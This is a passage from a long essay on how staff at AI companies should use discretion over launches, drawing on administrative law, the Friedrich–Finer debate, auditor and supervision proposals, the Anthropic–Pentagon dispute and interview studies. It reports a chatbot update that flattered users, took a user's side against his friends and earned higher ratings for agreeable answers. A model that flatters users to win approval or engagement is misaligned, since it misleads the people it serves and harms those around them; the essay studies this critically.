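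The claim that companies govern their users also needs limits. Lazar distinguishes governing from influence. Blocking copyright infringement enforces a norm, while a targeted advertisement only tries to sell something. Refusals, bans and usage rules clearly enforce norms. A flattering chatbot is harder to classify. It resembles an advertisement if the company designed it to keep users coming back. But Lazar thinks fair procedure matters most when someone with power settles disputes between other people, and a chatbot that takes a man's side against his friends comes close to that. Subscription prices and launch dates are ordinary business decisions, and the argument gives staff little reason to make them as an official would.

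### Comparing the systems with bureaucrats

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2023) compares AI systems used in public administration, rather than the people who make them, to street-level bureaucrats. She argues that these systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* adds that tools based on statistical regularities can mishandle unusual cases and obscure who is responsible. Schmitz and Bryson object to picturing an AI system as a number of identical officials, because nobody could count them, but they also worry about the loss of variety.

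In a welfare office with 50 officials, a client who meets an indifferent one may do better with another the next day. Everyone who uses a chatbot's default gets the same disposition, so these works still suggest that any variety has to come from the staff who build the system and set that default.

Staff also leave some discretion to the model itself. Lazar describes how Anthropic trained Claude partly by having a model rank its own responses against written principles. The principles overlapped, sometimes conflicted, and had no order of priority, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar objects that nobody can hold a model accountable for using discretion badly. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility disappears in this way "ethics sinks", and argue that people create them through design choices.

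In 1921, English courts struck down a licence condition that allowed a cinema to show only films approved by a private board of censors, because the licensing committee had given its power to the board. A few years later, they accepted a similar condition that let the local council overrule the board. By the same reasoning, AI staff could let a model apply their principles as long as they check its decisions and can correct them.

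### The lack of a public mandate

Unlike civil servants, AI staff don't get their authority from a legislature that voters can replace. Friedman made the same complaint about executives who pursue social aims.

Lazar agrees that good procedure can't supply the missing authority. His example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's decisions often seem reasonable to him and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it has no authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. An AI company could likewise give reasons for its decisions and treat similar cases the same way, and still have no right to decide what hundreds of millions of people may ask a chatbot.

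This objection counts more against the company's power than against the standards. Staff have to decide something while the question of authority remains open, and impartial decisions are better for the people affected than arbitrary ones. But staff should be more cautious than officials because they lack a mandate. A legislature tells officials which values to promote, whereas AI staff have often chosen the social values they weigh. They therefore have reason to rely on considerations that most users could accept, and to let outsiders review their larger decisions. Even for officials, scholars disagree about how far an inner sense of duty can replace outside control, as Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer did in the 1940s.

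### Customers who can leave

A person who needs a welfare payment usually has one place to get it, while a dissatisfied user can try another chatbot. The user also has no right to the service. Zacka distinguishes public agencies from charities and businesses because public agencies deal with people as citizens and provide services that citizens are entitled to.

Lazar doubts that users' freedom to leave can justify a company's power. That freedom doesn't protect outsiders from harm that users cause. Staying shows consent only if the user has an acceptable alternative, and a choice between two badly run services gives neither the right to govern. Even when users have a good alternative, a company that lets them only accept its terms or leave gives them no say in how it treats them.

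Lazar accepts, however, that the standards should depend on the stakes, and that digital companies currently have less power over people than states do. The freedom to leave often lowers those stakes. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a violent scene can try another within minutes, so a one-line explanation is probably enough. A security firm that can't get the only model able to find a certain kind of flaw has no alternative, so it should get fuller reasons and a chance to reply. The friends in the invented case were never customers, so they can't leave.

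### Loyalty to the owners

A company may give its best service to the customers who pay the most, but an official who gave better service in return for private payments would be corrupt. Zacka leaves for-profit agencies out of his study, partly because their managers also have to advance shareholders' interests. So impartiality for AI staff can't mean ignoring the owners' interests.

Judging impartially can mean considering the owners' interests only where they are relevant. Revenue is a good reason to offer a large customer a discount, but staff deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should disregard it because it isn't evidence of how dangerous the model is. Whether revenue is relevant to early access depends on the programme's purpose. A developer may reward a loyal customer with early access to a new writing tool. But if it releases a cybersecurity model early so that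 defenders can repair software before attackers get similar tools, it should choose the organisations that can repair the most.

The rule against bias is the hardest to apply to AI companies. If a company applied it as strictly as the House of Lords did in the canal case, nobody who owned the company's shares could decide on a launch. Delaware's rule on share ownership by directors of public benefit corporations is much more lenient. Administrative law also has an exception for necessity, which lets an official with an interest in the matter decide if nobody else has the power to. An AI company could rely on that exception for a while, but it could also pay the people who judge safety a fixed salary without shares, or have an outsider check their conclusions.

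### What the view advises about the chatbot update

The executive should start from the purpose of the decision, which is to find out whether the update is good enough for the people it will affect. The 4% rise in ratings and the testers' worry are relevant to that question, but the rival's launch next week is not. She may still consider the launch, for the owners' sake, when choosing between two acceptable dates.

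She should ask what the company did the last time testers disliked something about an update but couldn't measure it. If it held back an update that seemed rude, it needs a good reason to release one that seems to flatter users. If her bonus depends on this launch, someone else should decide. Whoever decides should hear from the testers, the product team and the support staff who read users' complaints. A rise in ratings may normally be enough for a release, but she still has to consider the testers' new concern.

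Of Heath's values, efficiency requires the staff member to count the harm to the man's friends as well as the benefit to users who like the update. Liberty is a reason to let adults choose a more agreeable chatbot, but not to make it everyone's default. She would therefore probably keep the old version as the default and offer the new one as a setting, with an honest description of the fault. If she limits the number of places at first, she should fill them by lot from the adults who apply, so that large spenders get no priority. She should also publish her reasons and give users a way to challenge them.

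But she could follow every procedural duty and still launch the update for everyone. Suppose she listened to the testers, found that several earlier updates with similar faults had done no noticeable harm, and explained in writing why she expected the same again. On the professional view, she would be wrong to launch without good grounds to believe the update was safe. By the standard for officials, she might have made a poor decision but would not have abused her discretion.

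## The view that outsiders should control the decision

An executive can follow every duty of an impartial official and still launch a flawed chatbot, and usually nobody outside the company can stop her. Supporters of a fourth view want outsiders to have that power. They would give part of the decision to a legislature, a regulator, a licensed auditor or a board that management doesn't control.

### Friedrich and Finer

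During the Second World War, two political scientists argued over the same question about civil servants. In *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility* (1940), Carl Friedrich of Harvard held that legislators can't supervise modern officials closely, because the work is too technical and officials make policy whenever they carry out a vague law. He relied instead on officials' expertise and inner sense of duty. To him, a responsible official respects the technical knowledge of the field, with fellow experts able to check this, and pays attention to what the public wants.

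Herman Finer replied the next year, in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*, that this left officials to judge their own conduct. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible, and to be able to punish them. He also distrusted officials who were so sure they knew what was good for people that they did more than the law required.

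Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, distinguishes accountability, which means obeying orders, from responsibility, which means acting on a judgement of the greater good. A person can have one without the other in a company as easily as in a ministry. A product manager who launches on the chief executive's instructions is accountable, even if she thinks the launch will hurt people.

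Friedrich's argument fits AI developers in one respect, because their staff know more about a new model than any legislator. But the argument also depends on fellow experts being able to see the work, and AI developers keep much of their work secret. Public feeling is also a poor guide if the company measures it by user ratings, because users can give flattering answers higher ratings.

Finer assumed that a parliament would tell officials what to do, but the laws on the most capable models leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Staff who simply obey orders therefore obey the chief executive, which is close to what Friedman recommended. For the control Finer wanted, someone outside the company has to issue the orders.

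According to *Carl Friedrich and the Cancellation of Pareto* (Turner, 2023), Friedrich defended President Hindenburg's use of emergency powers in Germany in 1930, expecting the professional civil service to keep the country constitutional and democratic. The civil service failed to do so, partly because a law of April 1933 let the Nazi government dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents. An inner check works only while the people who have it keep their jobs. Turner is a hostile critic, however, and one country's collapse can't settle the general question of whether to rely on officials. Outside control can fail as well. Friedrich opened his essay with the Munich agreement of 1938, which a British government answerable to Parliament had signed.

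Later research suggests that both men overlooked how everyday working relationships help to keep officials accountable. In *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023) drew on interviews with officials from numerous American agencies. They found that accountability comes partly from officials scrutinising each other's work and from the pairing of career civil servants with political appointees. Safety and product staff at an AI company can scrutinise each other too, but they all work for the same chief executive, and none of them answers to an elected government.

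### Weighing other people's rights

Suppose a company scans conversations for users who may be suicidal and has employees read the ones it flags. At one setting, the system flags 1,000 conversations a day. Twenty come from people in danger, and strangers read the private messages of the other 980. At a stricter setting, it flags 200 conversations, finds 12 people in danger and exposes 188 others. Engineers can measure all of this, but the measurements don't determine how much privacy to give up to find eight more people. The stricter setting is also cheaper, because the company needs fewer readers.

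Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, explain why such choices need democratic authority. They start from the premise that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty. To assess a risk to privacy or fairness, someone must decide what that value means, how to measure it, how to weigh it against other values and how much risk to accept. Experts can inform these decisions but can't settle them by measurement. If a company makes them, it balances other people's rights against each other while its own profit depends on the outcome.

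Going to court afterwards gives the people affected only limited protection. Orwat and colleagues point out that automated decisions are often hard to understand and to compare with how other people were treated, so people struggle to detect a wrong, let alone prove it. They were writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, under which most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance. They argue that this lets companies make value judgements and present them as technical assessments.

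But states have often not weighed the competing values either. Orwat and colleagues concede that laws are frequently compromises between interests, and that many leave judges to decide case by case what a right means. They recommend scientific and political debate, which may take years, but the company has to choose a setting for its scanner before it switches the system on. This supports outside review of the choice, or a provisional rule from a regulator, more than waiting for a legislature to decide how to weigh every value.

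### Auditors chosen by developers

A government without enough experts could license private bodies to check developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme of this kind. Developers who join would meet a heightened standard of care and, in exchange, be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. Several licensed bodies would compete, because Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough and wants to see different methods tried.

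Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models. Developers now change their models almost weekly, so a rule that applies only when a new model crosses a threshold will miss many changes. Regulating the company covers every model it builds, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research and business practices. A certifier with this remit could have examined how OpenAI approved its GPT-4o update. But Ball is mainly concerned with physical harm and lost property, so legislators would have to add harms such as flattery to the scheme.

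The protection from lawsuits can weaken a company's incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, a launch was expected to cause $5 million in harm, and the company expected to pay $1 million of it. With the protection, the company might expect to pay nothing if all the harm came from customers' misuse. That incentive would then have to come entirely from the certifier.

Several legislatures have taken up the idea, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five certifiers. A certificate would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers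 protection from tort liability, but AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session.

Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, and AI Frontiers objects that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution, strongly supports this objection. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

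Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to measure pollution a second time than to reassess the strength of an argument that a model is safe. But a government could copy the central fund and the random assignment without first solving this measurement problem.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. But insurance depends on lawsuits and, like them, would do little about harms that rarely reach court or catastrophes too large to insure.

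### Evaluators inside the companies and the White House accord

An auditor who reads a report after a launch can't prevent the launch. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, where they can watch the work and talk to staff every day. It limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. The Commission pays these inspectors and can order a plant to shut down. An evaluator who enters an AI company by invitation may learn just as much but have no power over a launch.

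On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Finer would hardly have called this outside control, since the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still have some indirect force, because a company that falsely tells investors it has an independent auditor may break securities law.

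If every developer had to follow the same limits, the argument that a cautious company only helps its rivals would no longer apply. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. Developers have useful knowledge to contribute to such rules, but each also has a reason to propose limits that it already meets and its competitors don't.

### The discretion of supervisors

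Outsiders who control the decision also have to use discretion. If a law allows only "acceptable" risk, an official or auditor has to decide what is acceptable, and may have less information than the company's staff.

Peter Wills addresses this problem in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Supervisors, in his sense, are regulatory staff, such as bank supervisors, who can demand information from a company and have significant discretion over how to respond. Wills accepts that supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability, though he thinks they often use that power well. He would therefore allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

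He concludes that supervision is justified for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. His first condition is plausible for catastrophic risks. Exact rules go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's repeated changes to its threshold for automated AI research suggest, and lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds a company's assets. Preventing mass deaths also seems important enough to justify giving officials some latitude. That case is harder to make for a chatbot's tone. An official who could decide how warmly a chatbot speaks to adults could also influence what it tells them about politics.

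The most uncertain part of this view is whether supervision would work. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although its supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had not made it fix its problems fast enough. AI supervisors would also have difficulty recruiting staff, because developers can pay far more.

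Even so, moving the decision to an outside supervisor matters, because she has no launch target and, under ordinary conflict rules, no shares in the company. A legislature can also question her about a bad decision and change her powers, which users can't do to a product manager, even a conscientious one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments are also customers with their own interests. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered Anthropic to give his department unrestricted use of its Claude models. Daily Nous' *Anthropic's Statement on the Department of War's Demands* reproduces part of Amodei's reply. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he said had never been part of the company's contracts.

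Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision, and he argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to do this. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly political. American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

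Anthropic has a strong claim to be heard on reliability because it builds and tests the models, and Friedrich would have recognised this appeal to expertise. But the department knows more about the battlefield and could reasonably ask for a test instead of a veto. Anthropic's technical knowledge gives it much less authority on surveillance. It can explain what its model makes possible, but Finer wanted elected representatives to answer questions like how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

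Finer's principle doesn't clearly favour the Pentagon either, because the Pentagon is not a legislature and Congress had not voted for AI surveillance on this scale. Congress had only failed to forbid the steps that make it possible. Until Congress decides, either the company acts on its view of what the law should say or the department uses a gap in the law.

The effect of a refusal also depends on whether other suppliers can do the work. If they can, the government can buy elsewhere when a company declines part of a contract, but a sole supplier that refuses may in effect change national policy. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes that OpenAI quickly signed its own defence contract, while claiming the same safeguards that the Pentagon had rejected from Anthropic. If OpenAI's claim is right, the department could accept the limits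 themselves, so the dispute was partly about who would have the final say.

Wroe thinks a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can match. He finds the Pentagon's position defensible for specific uses under civilian democratic oversight, at AI's current level of capability. But he argues that this position "doesn't scale", since AI may soon affect so much of security and civil life that a government can't act only as a customer and occasional regulator. Open Forum also quotes Altman suggesting that advanced AI might be better as a government project. A state that owned the models would no longer need a supplier's consent, so courts and legislators would have to provide the restraint that now comes from refusals like Anthropic's.

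The government punished Anthropic by ordering agencies to stop using its products and labelling it a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related supply-chain order while it considered a separate challenge. These cases concern how far the government may penalise a supplier that says no. A complete victory for Anthropic would protect its freedom to refuse, but Congress could still ban mass surveillance with AI or expressly permit it.

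For lawful but contested uses, the strongest arrangement is therefore for a legislature to set the general rule, the company to report what its model can and can't do reliably, and either side to be free to walk away from a contract. The company keeps some discretion until the legislature sets a rule, but it has no right to stop the government from buying the same service elsewhere.

### Davis on confining, structuring and checking

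In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, proposed to abolish discretion that serves no purpose and control the rest in three ways. Confining discretion means setting its limits, mainly through rules. Structuring it means governing how people decide within those limits, mainly through openness. Checking it means having someone else supervise or review the decision. Davis wanted officials' judgement to be controlled but not replaced with orders, and he sought the amount of each control that best suited the circumstances, which might be well short of the maximum.

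The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, replied that Davis never explained how to find the best amount of discretion and offered no before-and-after studies to show that his measures reduced injustice. Reiss also thought Davis had neglected professionals, whose work is largely judging individual cases and who often find rules alienating. AI companies employ many such people, and the companies' control measures are too recent to have much of a record.

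A rule that can block a launch limits discretion. OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for stopping a launch is a weak example, because someone still has to decide whether a problem is serious enough. Anthropic had a stronger rule against deploying models without adequate safeguards, but replaced it with narrower promises in February 2026. If a company's leaders can rewrite a rule, it limits their staff more than it limits them.

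Hospitals have better evidence on rules of this kind. A surgical checklist requires the team to stop before the first incision and confirm points such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals around the world and found that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. One possible explanation is that staff who are ordered to use a checklist can tick the boxes without making the checks. Staff at an AI company that required a review before every launch could similarly treat it as a formality.

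Rules can also create discretion, a problem Reiss noticed. A long rulebook gives officials more rules to choose from, and someone who wants a particular result may find a rule that permits it.

Written reasons help structure discretion by letting others see how it was used. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological experiments in which people had to explain their judgements. People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves to someone whose opinion they didn't know. When they learned this only after making up their minds, they mostly defended what they had decided. An executive should therefore write her reasons before she approves a launch, for a reader who hasn't told her which answer to give.

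Anthropic's Risk Reports include the company's argument about automated AI research, which gave outsiders something specific to question. METR was able to challenge part of the argument, though Anthropic still controlled the decision.

Reiss guessed that openness protects people better than rules or review, but is also the easiest of the three to evade. A court can hold public hearings but settle the important points in the judge's private office. Likewise, AI staff could make the real decision in a meeting without notes and then publish a tidy justification.

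A review board or trust can check the decision to deploy if it has the power to, but many ethics boards only advise. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after protests over two of its members. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an AI ethics board for three years. In June 2022, it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the board had no power to order, but a board can use this method only once.

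Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power because its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. But Meta appoints the trustees, and critics accuse the board of avoiding controversial decisions. The board's powers also concern posts, so it is a poor guide to how a board would handle the launch of a model worth billions of dollars.

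Legal power over the whole company may not be enough either. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but it normally learns about decisions under the release policy only afterwards, so it is more of a check on the people who run the company than on any particular launch.

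Davis believed that groups decide better than individuals because members correct each other's weaknesses. Reiss answered that research at the time didn't confirm this. A board's value for a launch decision also depends partly on whether its members can see the evidence in time, refuse the launch, and keep their positions afterwards.

### Outside control of the chatbot update

Almost no outsider would review the flattering update in the hypothetical case. The update falls below every danger threshold, and Ball's certifiers would focus on physical harm and property loss. Under Wills's conditions, it would be hard to justify giving a government supervisor power over chatbots' personalities, because of the risk to free speech and because the size of the harm is uncertain.

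The company could still give up part of the decision. Under a rule adopted before this launch, a written objection from the testers would suspend any update for up to ten days. The executive would write down why she wanted to go ahead, including how she interpreted the 4% rise in ratings. A reviewer from outside the company, with experience of mental health care, would then read both documents and some of the conversations. The reviewer could release the update, limit it to volunteers or hold it until the testers had measured the fault. An industry fund could appoint and pay the reviewer, to avoid the problem the auditors in Gujarat had.

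Under this arrangement, the company would lose its week's lead over the rival. The testers would also gain considerable power and might object to every change they disliked. The company could limit this by publishing how often they objected and how often the reviewer agreed. After reading the conversations, the reviewer would probably allow a trial for volunteers and block the general release, because he would have no bonus that depended on next week's launch and the old version would still work.

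## Whether commercial pressure changes what staff decide

An outside reviewer is useful mainly because their pay and career don't depend on the launch. This assumes that bonuses, rivals and release dates change what people inside the company decide. These pressures could affect decisions in three ways, and each would need a different remedy.

In the invented case of the flattering chatbot update, it would be overruling if the executive believed the testers but launched anyway because a rival was launching next week. It would be biased judgement if the testers wanted the launch to succeed and gradually persuaded themselves that the fault was mild. It would be silence if a tester left the fault out of her report because she had never seen anyone delay a launch over a chatbot's tone. Giving testers the power to block a launch would help against overruling, but it would do nothing if they had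 already decided the fault was trivial.

### What would count as evidence

Cases where executives overrule staff are the easiest to document. An email exchange in which staff describe a risk and an executive replies with a release date is good evidence, though the executive may also have thought the risk was small. Comparing the decision with a similar one made without a deadline would help show whether the date affected the outcome.

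Biased judgement is harder to detect because the people affected believe what they say. Researchers need to give the same evidence to people with different incentives and compare their conclusions. A company could also compare its staff's forecasts with what happened after launch. If staff repeatedly put the chance of a serious fault at 1%, but such faults appeared after 5% of launches, they were too optimistic. If outsiders with the same test results made better forecasts, the staff's position in the company would be a likely cause of that optimism.

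When staff keep quiet about a concern, they leave very little evidence. A launch file with no objections could mean that the product was safe, that staff noticed nothing, or that they noticed a problem and didn't mention it. An anonymous survey before the launch could help separate these explanations. This kind of silence is common in other industries. Frances Milliken and colleagues (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or thought that speaking up would change nothing, and employees can have these reasons for keeping quiet without commercial pressure.

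### Experiments on conflicts of interest

The best evidence of biased judgement comes from laboratory experiments. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants identical information about a fictional company for sale. Each participant played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors first estimated the company's value for their clients. The researchers then asked for a private estimate and paid participants according to how close it was to a figure set by impartial experts.

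Even when accuracy paid better than pleasing their clients, the sellers' auditors gave private estimates about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors did. This suggests that they believed their own figures, although the relationship with the client was imaginary and had only just begun. Professional auditors also showed a bias towards the client.

AI companies could remove a financial conflict of interest by paying safety staff a fixed salary without shares, but the experiment suggests those staff might still be biased. Its participants were biased by taking a side, even when they would have earned more by being accurate. A safety researcher who has worked beside the product team for a year may have a stronger attachment than any of the participants did. On the other hand, her colleagues can check her work, her reputation depends on being right, and her job is to find faults. The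 experiment can't show whether these differences outweigh the attachment. Its participants also estimated a price, which is simpler than judging how a chatbot might affect a lonely person.

Telling people about a conflict of interest may not protect them from it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having students guess the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and then recommend a figure. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In two other groups, they earned more when the guess was high, and in one of those groups the estimators knew this.

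| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From high guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From high guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the average guess still rose by $1.33, and the estimators earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning and expected the estimators to discount the advice.

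A product manager could have the same effect by telling the executive that her own bonus depends on a launch. She may argue harder for the launch because she has been open about her interest, and the executive may not know how much to discount her enthusiasm. But the advisers in the experiment were students who couldn't refuse the conflict of interest and had no reputation to protect. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. A company that had to publish its launch bonuses might therefore stop paying them.

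### What staff have told researchers

Interviews with people who work on AI provide better evidence of overruling. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), Ahlawat interviewed 26 professionals in the United States between February and July 2023. All had worked on the ethics of AI products within the previous three years, at eight companies that mainly ran social media or sold software and services to businesses. Eighteen worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

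One applied scientist's team had three months to reduce the harms of a major product before launch. Managers told the scientist, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," although the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice elsewhere. Participants at different companies also said that people inside the company already knew about some of the faults that made the news after a launch.

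Many participants didn't want the power to decide. They saw their job as giving product teams accurate information, and one thought product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. So when a product team rejects an ethics team's advice, the ethics team may regard this as a normal division of work.

The interviews also contain some of the clearest evidence that staff hold back requests. Participants narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse, so a count of rejected requests would miss the ones they never made. One product manager said that if fairness work carried no legal risk and would seriously hurt a product, there was "virtually no way" to get it started.

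Pressure sometimes helped these staff. A lawyer who said a regulation required a change could override objecting executives, and ethics teams gained influence during elections or after bad publicity. But teams that concentrated on legal compliance had less time for problems the law didn't cover. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people who worked on ethics, so their study lacks the accounts of the product teams that turned those people down.

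More recent interviews are harder to interpret. For her doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed AI practitioners about how they understand bias. One consultant told her that "the business incentive is to move fast" and that ethical checks came second to delivery dates. A data scientist said that people could point out a bias but still had to deliver the product. An AI architect said that developers find it hard to see what is wrong with their models: "We trust them because we build them." That is biased judgement, but pride in one's own work could cause it without commercial pressure. The dissertation also reports its sample size inconsistently, giving nine participants in the abstract, ten in a table and eleven in the findings.

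Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, looked more directly at how people reason. They held 30-minute interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Each participant discussed three invented dilemmas from manufacturing, such as whether an AI agent should use aggressive but legal tactics, or schedule workers in a way that disadvantages one group.

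Participants mostly reasoned in one of three ways. Some relied on the law and the customer's wishes, some on technical safeguards and human review, and some on moral duties that go beyond the law. A software engineer in the customer-centred group asked whether OneNote, a note-taking program, would be at fault if he used it to plan a robbery. This reasoning makes a risk seem smaller by treating it as the customer's responsibility, as the health-care developers interviewed by Nichol and colleagues also did. But the interviews can't show that commercial pressure produced it, because people who already think this way may be more likely to take jobs selling software. The categories are also uncertain, because Roberts and Zarrin quote one engineering manager to illustrate reasoning about design, then describe the same person as consistently focused on customers.

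Silence can also occur where profit matters less. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They included police officers, researchers, commercial developers and people who support survivors. The interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026, lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that someone must perceive a concern, judge it important, act on it and build a response into the system, and that the concern can be lost at any of these stages. For example, a developer may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements by people who do sex work by choice. An investigator may see this as a technical question about detection, while someone who supports survivors may see a danger of exposing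 people to the police. Both may want to prevent exploitation. Staff at an AI company could likewise fail to object because of their training or role, so critics shouldn't assume that commercial pressure is the reason.

A company's public statements are even weaker evidence of what staff don't say. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, which mentioned safety and risk far more often. OpenAI chose those words for the public, and its staff may talk quite differently in a launch meeting.

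The four interview studies cover roughly 60 people in total. The researchers don't identify any of them as working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but some may work for other large developers, since three of the studies include people from unnamed technology companies. The studies make it plausible that product teams overrule staff and that staff learn to ask for less. They can't show how often either happens at the companies with the most capable models, where safety staff may have more influence and the commercial stakes are higher.

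### The flattering update

Most of the evidence for those companies comes from individual cases, and OpenAI's are the best documented. OpenAI had faced complaints about rushed testing before the over-agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to Ayag's summary of a Washington Post report for the news site Rappler, the company compressed safety tests to meet the date of GPT-4o's first release in May 2024. One of three anonymous employees said that OpenAI planned the post-launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff.

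OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update describes a mistake of judgement, in which the company trusted good user ratings over its testers' vague unease. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries gave a somewhat different account in The New York Times in November 2025. They reported that users in a trial had been more likely to return each day to the new version, and that OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy.

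If the newspaper is right, this was closer to overruling than OpenAI's account suggests. Neither account proves that money decided the matter, since staff could have believed that people return to a chatbot because it helps them. But daily use also brings in revenue, so the company had a commercial reason to trust the measure that favoured the launch.

The pressure continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. In August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less, then restored the older model for paying customers within days because many complained. According to the same New York Times report, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that October that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Staff who proposed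 a less agreeable default that autumn would have known that it might reduce daily users, though the target doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard.

### Sexual content for adults

In August 2025, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Elon Musk's company xAI had introduced a flirtatious animated companion in July. In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults, starting in December.

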